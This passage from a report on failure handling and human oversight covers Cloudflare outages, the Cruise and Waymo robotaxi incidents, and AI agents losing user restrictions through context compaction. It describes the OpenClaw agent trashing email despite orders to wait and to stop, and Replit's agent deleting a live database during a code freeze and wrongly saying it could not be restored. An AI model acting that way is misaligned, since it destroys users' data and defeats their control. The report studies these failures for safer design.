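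Access kept users whose logins failed from reaching the applications behind it, and Cloudflare correctly recorded the logins that succeeded. Email Security kept delivering messages, even though it had lost one of its sources of data on the reputation of senders' addresses and some actions that move suspicious messages out of inboxes had failed. Cloudflare later reviewed and corrected all the messages affected by the failed moves and found no critical harm. Such a review is enough for ordinary advertisements, which can be removed after delivery, but it comes too late for someone who has already typed a password into a fraudulent page.

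Engineers took about three hours to find and fix the cause, partly because the network kept recovering. Only some database machines had the new permissions, so the file, which was rebuilt every five minutes, could come out good or bad each time. The pattern looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. At 14:30, engineers restored a good file across the network and most traffic resumed.

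Cloudflare's debugging tools made the outage slightly worse. They collect extra information about unexpected errors, and there were so many errors that the tools used large amounts of processing power and slowed the remaining traffic. Limiting the detail collected for each error would preserve a record of every failure without overloading the machines.

### The last good file, then no file

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, when it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. It then prioritised a repair programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". Cloudflare (2026) reports that the programme finished in spring 2026.

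Cloudflare's main new tool, Snapstone, releases configuration changes in stages, as the company already did with software. A new bot file should reach a small share of traffic first, and if errors rise, the system automatically restores the old file. Cloudflare also split some services into separate copies for different groups of customers, and it releases changes to free customers first. New coding rules forbid the shortcut that caused the November crash, and AI reviewers check all the company's code against these rules.

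If a Cloudflare server still receives a bot file that it can't read, it keeps using the last good one (failing stale). If it has no good file, it fails open and serves the website without bot detection. This order is sensible because a slightly old file still catches most bots.

Failing open breaks the ordering rule when the website uses the score as a safety check. For example, if a shop requires a good score before anyone can try a password, serving the login page without a score lets login attempts proceed without their safety check, which the rule forbids. No oversight control is lost if the shop uses the score only to count visitors.

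An exception is defensible when it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose one request in five comes from an unwanted bot. Refusing every request turns away four real visitors for each bot it stops, so failing closed is worthwhile only if a bot's request does more than four times the harm of a lost visit. A bot that copies a product page probably doesn't do that much harm, but one that tries a stolen password might. The shop could therefore keep its product pages open and, until the scores are available again, ask for a code sent by text message at login.

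Failing open is also easier to justify when attackers can't cause the failure. Cloudflare builds the bot file itself, so outsiders would find it hard to corrupt. But large outages are public knowledge, so attackers can exploit one they couldn't have caused. Ideally, the website's owner should decide in advance whether to fail open or closed, since the owner bears the losses. Cloudflare describes making this choice itself for each failure case, based on whether reduced service is better than none.

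Staged release also delays protection. The December outage began with an urgent change to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. Sending that change out slowly would have made an outage less likely but left more websites exposed for longer. Cloudflare now stages its configuration changes "in most cases", which leaves room for emergencies. Google has promised more strictly to stage all globally copied data, regardless of how quickly the business needs it to spread. That delay could be dangerous when the change withdraws a permission.

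### How long to trust an old permission

An old bot file becomes less useful gradually, but a permission can become invalid instantly. Companies tend to withdraw permissions when the danger is greatest, such as after a theft or a suspicious payment.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, the paper whose agents freeze at their last working configuration, has rules for stale data that designers could adapt. The rules concern sensor readings from data centres, not permissions. Each reading carries a timestamp and has a maximum age that depends on how fast the quantity changes. When a reading is too old, the response depends on what it measures:

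- For slowly changing quantities, such as water use, the system uses a forecast or the latest reading with a wider margin of error.
- For spare electrical capacity, it assumes a cautious minimum.
- Where no substitute is safe, as with an alarm on a network link, it postpones the decision.

The paper sets a five-minute age limit for readings of the electricity grid's carbon intensity. Work routed using a 15-minute-old reading could go to a site that has since exceeded the operator's carbon limit.

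Under these rules, the accounts agent could use yesterday's copy of a supplier's postal address and a low estimate of the remaining budget. It would have to stop if it couldn't confirm its own authority to pay.

*ChurnBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents use stored data, supports setting separate limits. It finds that exposure to stale data depends on the refresh interval multiplied by how often the data changes. With data up to 28 days old, outdated user statuses caused 15 errors. Refreshing the statuses daily eliminated these errors, while contract terms, which rarely change, could wait 30 days. By the same reasoning, a permission that changes once a year has about a 1 in 365 chance of being wrong after a day. But that average understates the risk if the permission changes just after somebody steals the agent's key.

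A limit based on possible losses is more reliable. Suppose the accounts agent renews its permission at 9:50 and the policy service fails immediately afterwards. At 10:00, the finance director decides to withdraw the agent's authority, but the service doesn't return until 12:50. The agent makes one $200 payment a minute:

| How long the permission lasts | Payments made after 10:00 | Value | Payments refused by 12:50 |
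|---|---|---|---|
| No time (a live check for each payment) | 0 | $0 | 180 |
| 5 minutes | 0 | $0 | 175 |
| 1 hour | 50 | $10,000 | 120 |
| 24 hours | 170 | $34,000 | 0 |

The five-minute permission had expired before the director acted. In the worst case, if she had acted just after a renewal, the agent could have made five more payments, worth $1,000. The largest possible loss is the permission's lifetime in minutes multiplied by the number of payments per minute and the size of each payment. A company willing to risk $2,000 could let the permission last ten minutes. The agent would then keep paying suppliers through short interruptions but stop during a long outage.

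Even short delays matter when a system is busy. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents, updates its policies every 60 seconds. At 500,000 actions an hour, agents could take about 8,194 actions under an old policy between updates. The design also has an emergency signal that takes less than a second, but an attacker can block it to keep the old policy in force or trigger it repeatedly to overload the system.

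*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a stricter system. At its higher security levels, it treats a permission as withdrawn if it can't reach the service that lists withdrawn permissions. An attacker therefore can't keep using a withdrawn permission by cutting the system off from that list. *Faramesh*'s conditions for reusing a decision have a similar effect, because they require the policy to be unchanged, and nobody can confirm that while the policy service is down.

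*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested what happens when agents rely on an old policy. Agents using a stored copy broke the current policy in 120 of 240 trials, while those that reread the policy first broke it in one. The 50% rate doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, because half the trials involved actions that the current policy forbade. An added check of the policy's version blocked wrong actions but could also hold back permitted ones.

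A stored refusal carries much less risk than a stored permission. If the agent keeps obeying a refusal that the director has lifted, the company loses some capability, but nobody gains authority they shouldn't have. Systems can therefore let permissions expire quickly and keep refusals in force until the policy service returns. For the same reason, they can send withdrawals everywhere at once while releasing new permissions in stages. A mistaken withdrawal might lock out every user and cause a serious outage, but it wouldn't expose anyone's data.

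During Cloudflare's November outage, existing Cloudflare Access sessions continued, but attempts to change Access settings either failed or took effect very slowly. An administrator might have been unable to remove a dismissed employee that morning, even while the same system was refusing legitimate employees who tried to log in.

### Locked out by the failed controls

If the finance director can withdraw the agent's authority only through the policy service, she can't do it while the service is down. Engineers call it a circular dependency when the means of controlling or repairing a system depends on the system itself. She needs a method that doesn't rely on the service, such as asking the bank to block the agent's account.

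During Cloudflare's November outage, customers could have reduced the damage by changing their settings, but the control panel used Turnstile to check logins, and Turnstile was down. Only customers with an open session or an API key could still get in. When the control panel recovered, a backlog of login attempts overloaded it for most of another hour, much as the restarts had overloaded Google's database.

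The June outage had already exposed this weakness. According to Hartman and Desai, ordinary logins to the control panel failed then because Turnstile was unavailable. An emergency override for disconnecting WARP, the software that links employees' devices to Cloudflare's network, also failed because it depended on Workers KV. Five months later, the control panel still depended on Turnstile.

Cloudflare's engineers also had trouble reaching some tools they needed for repairs. The company protects its internal tools with its own security products, and these blocked staff during both the November and December outages. The access controls worked as intended, since they shouldn't admit everyone who claims to be an engineer, but the delays prolonged the outages for customers.

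Google had a similar problem on 12 June. BTW Media notes that running services mostly continued, but many customers had trouble using the tools for inspecting, changing and recovering them. Google has promised to keep its monitoring and status reporting available when the rest of its cloud is down. But hidden dependencies are hard to remove completely. Google Cloud (2026) reports that when one of its London data centres lost power in October 2026, the trouble spread to neighbouring zones partly because their management systems depended on the failed zone.

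Cloudflare responded to its own lockout by expanding break-glass (emergency) access. Previously, only a few people could use its emergency routes, which reached few tools. The company reviewed the tools that engineers need to observe, diagnose and change its network, then built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, for use when the normal route is down. Backup routes are better than turning authorisation off because the system still checks who is asking.

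An emergency route that nobody has practised may fail when people need it, because the software behind it has changed or staff don't remember the steps. After exercises in small teams, Cloudflare held a drill across its engineering department on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 people. The drill shows that the company took preparation seriously, but it hasn't published how long participants took to regain access or how many failed to do so.

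Wider access also gives attackers more people to target. If each person with emergency access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having their credentials stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 0.5% with five people and 18% with 200. A company can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve each use and ending access automatically after an hour. It should also log each use outside the network the engineers are repairing.

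## Driverless cars that stopped: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

Unlike a web service that stops answering, a driverless car that stops can block a fire engine or pin an injured person. Two incidents in San Francisco tested the assumption that a stopped car is safe. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On 20 December 2025, during a power cut, robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, blocked streets while waiting for human confirmation that they could cross junctions.

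### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The engineering society SAE defines "minimal risk condition" in J3016, its vocabulary for automated driving. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, and SAE states in J3016 that the document is not a safety standard.

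Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he has pushed for four years for the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard that a stop must meet. His argument affects how robotaxis are classified under J3016, in which a level 3 system relies on a person to take over when prompted, while a level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith argues that a car awaiting remote help is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it is arguably level 3, even though nobody is at the wheel.

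The definition leaves companies to decide where and how their cars should stop. Cruise had ranked faults in five "degraded states", each with its own response. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, describes the ranking in an analysis that Cruise (2024) published with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

| State | Fault | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Finish the shift |
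| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if needed, then go for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts safe driving at risk | Pull over at the roadside and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow to a stop on the backup system, steering clear of junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This is bounded degradation, and the table also ranks the places to stop. A car that can still steer well goes to the roadside, and a car stops in its lane only if it can do nothing better. The ranking makes sense for a failed camera, since other traffic may hit a car left in a live lane, but it assumes that the car can reach the roadside without hurting anyone.

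### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side, where a pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Exponent reconstructed the next 12 seconds from the robotaxi's own data:

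| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, travelling at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
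| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds puts it in a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having travelled about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Accounts differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent's summary suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have prevented it. But Exponent also calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had requested braking as soon as she landed in its lane. Koopman thinks the danger was apparent earlier. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't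 account for the possible effects of one, and the car kept accelerating.

The second movement is less disputed. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The robotaxi drove on because its software got the direction of the impact wrong. The software located impacts using the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before the collision, the pedestrian was too low and too close for most of the car's laser sensors, which detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over in the outermost lane rather than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

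The car would not have moved again without a second mistake. It was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it had no lane left to pull into. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the position as a stopping place.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The collision detector was running but returned a wrong result, which a fail-closed rule doesn't catch. Uncertainty about what the car had hit didn't contribute either. Cruise had sensibly programmed the software to treat any object other than a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a pedestrian, and the car still chose the wrong response.

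A further misreading limited the harm. The car stopped dragging her because its software mistook the wheel-speed mismatch for a fault in the vehicle, not because it had detected her. Quinn Emanuel's report says the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent calls the response to the mismatch an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman notes that the corresponding entry in Cruise's table describes gradual slowing.

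### Choosing a fallback when the diagnosis may be wrong

After an impact with a person, the car could either stay where it was or pull over. The consequences depended on where the person was:

| | Person beside the car | Person under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | The car blocks a lane | The car blocks a lane |
| Pull over | The lane clears | The car drags the person |

Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm from dragging them, and W the harm from blocking the lane until a person has looked at the scene. W includes the risk that another vehicle hits the stopped car. Pulling over is the better choice only if

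p × D < W.

Suppose dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for half a minute. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. Cruise's software could not have ruled that out with enough certainty, because the car's body blocked its sensors' view of the space underneath.

Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote assistants to move again, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* also recommends waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian. The wait would have been short, because the assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, though it was already pulling over by then. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

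Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded robotaxis that blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design. But a rule to stay put after hitting a person would have blocked very few roads. According to Cruise, this was its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. The software also treated small unidentified objects as people, so the rule would have applied somewhat more often than that, but it would still have disrupted traffic very little.

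Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It stated in its recall report that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

### What Cruise told regulators

The collision also tested another oversight control, the evidence available to people outside the company. Within seconds, the car sent the remote assistants a three-second video of the impact. A 14-second version followed about three minutes later, but neither showed the dragging. A 45-second recording that did show it was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28. If the first video had continued until the car's final stop, staff could have seen the dragging within minutes.

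By then, some staff had learned of it in other ways. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees, including some who briefed officials on 3 October, had received the information before the briefings. Cruise planned to play the full recording, let "the video speak for itself", and then answer questions. In several meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise described what the officials had missed.

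| Authority | What it learned on 3 October | When it got a fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | They saw the full video and discussed the dragging | The same day |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | The dragging didn't play in the meeting; Cruise sent the full video later that day | Cruise first mentioned the dragging in a written crash report on 2 November |
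| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits driverless cars | The DMV says Cruise didn't disclose the dragging | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which permits paid rides | By phone, that the car had stopped at once and contacted remote assistance | 19 October |

The DMV first heard about the second movement from another government agency. Cruise claimed that it offered the CPUC the full video on the first day, and its own messages support this, but a CPUC analyst stated under oath that Cruise made no such offer. In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), the CPUC counted 15 days without a full account from Cruise and added that leaving out essential facts can break the commission's rules even if nobody intended to mislead.

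Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence it reviewed didn't establish an intent to deceive. That conclusion warrants caution because the firm didn't interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions.

The conclusion also fits poorly with Cruise's admission in November 2024 that it gave NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes the admission as part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets their conditions. The reports due one day and ten days after the crash both omitted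 the dragging, although NHTSA already had the full video.

Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under that agreement. NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and required Cruise to report regularly on its operations. According to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise also agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million.

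Losing permission to operate probably cost the company much more. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman argues that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was the main reason the company eventually had to shut down its operations.

### The Waymo blackout

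Waymo's cars caused trouble for nearly the opposite reason, because they waited for remote workers when they could usually have moved. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it should cross.

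Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo reported in a CPUC filing that 829 of its cars operated in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., which works out to an average of roughly eight dark signals per car.

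Fortune described cars that stopped in the middle of junctions and forced other drivers to swerve around them. One resident found five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home. Officials at a later city hearing said that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, according to a summary by the county transport authority, SFCTA. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo apologised at the hearing.

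Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars didn't appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening and restarted it on Sunday afternoon.

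The two incidents suggest when a car should wait for human help. A car that has hit a pedestrian can wait with little disruption, because such collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once. But one substation fire can leave hundreds of cars facing dark traffic signals within minutes. A team that easily handles the usual scattered requests may then be far too small.

### How a backlog grows

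As an illustration, with numbers that don't come from Waymo, suppose 50 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 100 a minute. If cars send 80 requests a minute, the operators can keep up. If a blackout raises this to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a minute, and after 20 minutes 1,000 cars are waiting. If operators answer requests in order, a car that sends one at that point waits ten minutes.

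In general, if requests arrive at a rate λ and operators clear them at a rate μ, then after t minutes of overload

backlog = (λ − μ) × t, and wait for a new request = (λ/μ − 1) × t.

The wait depends on how far demand exceeds capacity and for how long. Delays continue after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 80 a minute, the operators reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another 50 minutes to clear it.

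The backlog can't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose the fleet has 1,500 cars, and each sends a help request once every ten minutes of driving. At first they send 150 requests a minute. Once 500 cars are standing still, the other 1,000 send only 100 a minute, which the operators can handle. The backlog then stays at about 500, but a third of the fleet is blocking the road at any given time.

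Hiring 25 more operators would be enough to handle the surge, though most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Asking the existing 50 to answer in 20 seconds would also be enough, but they would check less carefully. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that people who face a long run of requests may already be approving too many.

Managing the queue of requests better could help, even without more staff or faster answers. Before Waymo had explained the jams, Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If operators answer requests in the order they arrive, a car could get its answer and still be stuck behind one that asked later. Operators could instead give priority to the car at the front, or to one that is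 blocking an ambulance.

An operator could also answer some requests from several cars at once. If five cars are waiting at the same dark signal, the operator could confirm to all five that the signal is out and that the four-way-stop rule applies. Each car would still have to check the traffic itself, because a gap that is safe for the first car may have closed by the time the fifth reaches the junction.

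### Slow down, stop admitting trips or let cars decide

If requests still exceed what people can review, the company has to reduce them. It can slow the fleet down, stop accepting new trips or let cars make more decisions alone. To compare these options, suppose the cars in the example cross 600 dark signals a minute and ask for confirmation at one in four, which produces the 150 requests.

Slowing the cars or routing them around the blackout reduces the number of crossings. If it halves them to 300 a minute, the cars send 75 requests a minute and the operators clear a backlog of 1,000 in 40 minutes. The cars still send as many requests per crossing, so the company keeps the human check but gives up speed. However, slow cars can hold up traffic, and some passengers will need to travel through the blackout area.

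Stopping new trips also preserves the check, but it works gradually because cars already carrying passengers still have to cross junctions. In the example, a company that acts after five minutes has 250 cars waiting, while one that acts after 20 minutes has 1,000, which supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. The cars also need somewhere to go. Waymo says it told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

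Letting cars make more crossings without a person's confirmation keeps the service running. If they request confirmation at one crossing in ten instead of one in four, requests fall to 60 a minute and the backlog clears in 25 minutes. But the cars make 90 more unconfirmed crossings a minute, or 5,400 an hour. If confirmation prevents one crash in every 10,000 crossings, this choice causes about one extra crash every two hours. If it prevents one in a million, this choice causes about one extra crash every eight days of continuous blackout, and the blocked ambulances are probably the greater danger.

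Waymo used the second option when it paused the service that night, but chose the third for its lasting change. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Its software update gives the cars more information about regional power cuts so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures, work more closely with the mayor's office and update its training for first responders. It had already trained more than 25,000 of them.

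The update follows the ordering rule if Waymo decided in advance, after testing, that cars with good information about a power cut can cross certain junctions without an operator's confirmation. It would break the rule if it dropped the confirmation only when operators were too busy. Waymo's description fits the first case, since the update responds to the power cut and not to the length of the queue.

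The 7,000 crossings are encouraging but don't prove that the cars can do without the check. Even if none ended in a crash, the true crash rate could plausibly be as high as one in 2,300 crossings, by the statistical rule of three. Waymo's post doesn't separate crossings that a person confirmed from those the car made alone, and only the second group is evidence for the update.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the San Francisco blackout showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Within days of the blackout, a California regulator said it was looking into the stalled cars, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo has since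 won further approvals, including one from CPUC staff (2026) for a filing effective 14 August.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in place after an earthquake, flood or fire. Smith says a complete loss of wireless service would cut cars off from all remote help, though he doesn't know what backup connections Waymo has. He and his colleague Matt Wansley want companies, regulators and local officials to plan together for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and cars that block the road.

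In such an emergency, extra operators and a better queue would not help, and a car that waits for permission could wait for hours. It would need to be able to clear the junction and park without permission, even if it then took no more trips. But after a collision with a person, it should still stay where it is, because a lost connection doesn't make it any safer to drive away with someone underneath.

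## An approval rule lost from an agent's memory

Waymo's software requires its cars to ask for confirmation at some dark signals, and that rule stays in place however long a car runs. People often give language-model agents a similar rule by typing it into the conversation, and an agent can lose that text while it works. Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), described such a loss on 23 February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, to her email. It began deleting messages, although she had told it to ask first.

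### Yue's inbox

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts. Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest which messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. She believes OpenClaw lost the instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation to make room.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash every older message that wasn't on a list to keep. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., she sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed all the processes there.

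Accounts of the damage vary. IBTimes UK reports that thousands of messages vanished, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

The cause is also uncertain, because the explanation is Yue's reading of one session. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in OpenClaw's files and may have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. OpenClaw may have held those messages until it finished the commands already under way. If so, the stop control had a separate fault.

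### How a summary drops a restriction

A language model works only from the text it receives with each request. Its context window is the most text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). When a long job approaches that limit, the software running the agent usually performs compaction, replacing older messages with a summary. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full conversation remains on disk, but the model receives only the recent messages intact and a summary of the older ones.

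Suppose a clerk asks the accounts agent to check 400 unpaid invoices and pay nothing until she approves the list. The agent runs out of room after 300 invoices. Its context might change like this:

| | Before compaction | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Go through the unpaid invoices and tell me which are correct." | "Goal: process the unpaid invoices." |
| Restriction | "Don't pay anything until I've approved the list." | (missing) |
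| Progress | The text of 300 invoices | "300 checked, 280 correct and ready to pay." |
| Payment tool | Available | Available |

When the clerk comes back from lunch and types "carry on", the agent has a goal, 280 invoices marked ready and a payment tool, so it pays the invoices. Nothing crashes and no check times out. Compaction has removed the authority control but left the agent's powers unchanged, which is the reverse of what the ordering rule requires. The full conversation is still on disk, so an auditor could later prove that the clerk had forbidden the payments.

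Summaries tend to lose restrictions because they are designed to help the agent continue its task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the process prioritizes objectives, the state of the work and next steps. A standing restriction is none of these. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restriction is also harder to recover than the state of the work. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a rule that appeared only in the conversation may exist nowhere else the agent looks. OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes to files before compaction, which helps only if the agent treats the restriction as important and reads the note later.

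### How often restrictions survive

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's case with an agent that could list, read and delete emails. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted mail in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary omitted the restriction (37%) and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message, so they are less independent than 100 separate trials.

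Restating the restriction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The reminder probably failed in some sessions because the summary could also change the task. In one session, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different restrictions into long conversations, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. They had made many of these conversations by joining unrelated ones, which may have made the restrictions look irrelevant. But the summaries did little better on restrictions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, where no method kept more than 28.6%. Restrictions survived more often in shorter conversations. In one set, about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the length grew towards 100,000.

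Most of those summaries came from small or openly available models. Salle and colleagues tested more capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long programming jobs with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The first summary therefore lost about a third of the rules, while each later one lost roughly 7% of those remaining, so a rule that gets into the first summary has a good chance of lasting. These figures come from only two programming tasks.

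Salle and colleagues also examined real coding sessions and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The scores of the two models with the largest context windows barely changed when compaction happened more often, so developers could easily miss the lost rules if they test only whether the agent finishes its job.

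*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. Chen gave seven models a rule and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was visible, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of trials. When Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of trials. Adding the rule to the same summary reduced that to zero. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in a long conversation that had not been compacted, so length alone wasn't the cause.

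The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries by a DeepSeek model, though each figure comes from only 15 trials. A company that tests only the acting model could therefore overestimate how safe its agent is.

Chen found that the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only six for general safety norms, such as protecting a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training, while a company's spending limit may exist only in the context. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% overall rate is not a forecast for real products. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%.

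### An instruction that the agent still had

An agent can also ignore a restriction that is still in its memory. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes, and according to the AI Incident Database, the agent had received repeated instructions not to make any. It still deleted the production database, which held the application's live data.

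According to SFist (2025), the agent later admitted ignoring a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It could still quote the directive, so compaction is an unlikely explanation. Its statement that it had "panicked" explains little, because a language model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but in a later post reproduced by LatestLY, he said the rollback had worked.

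In both cases, the user gave an instruction that no software enforced:

| | OpenClaw, February 2026 | Replit, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Suggest deletions, then wait | Change nothing, and show proposed changes first |
| What the agent could do anyway | Trash email | Delete the live database |
| Probable reason the instruction failed | Compaction removed it | The agent didn't follow it |
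| What limited the damage | Yue killed the processes | Lemkin restored the data |

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes. Fortune (2025) lists automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a "planning-only" mode for discussing work without risk to live code. Tom's Hardware interpreted his response to mean that a code freeze would hold in future.

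Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes if the development agent has no credentials for the live one. The agent then can't delete live data, whatever it remembers or decides. A planning mode offers similar protection if it removes the tools that make changes, but much less if it only tells the agent not to use them. Rollback limits the harm afterwards.

Rollback can also erase instructions. According to Replit's description, quoted in The Stack, the feature restores the AI's conversation context along with the code and database. If a user declares a freeze at noon and then restores the 11 a.m. version, the agent may have no record of the freeze. A freeze stored as a permission outside the restored environment would survive the rollback.

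### Safeguards inside the model

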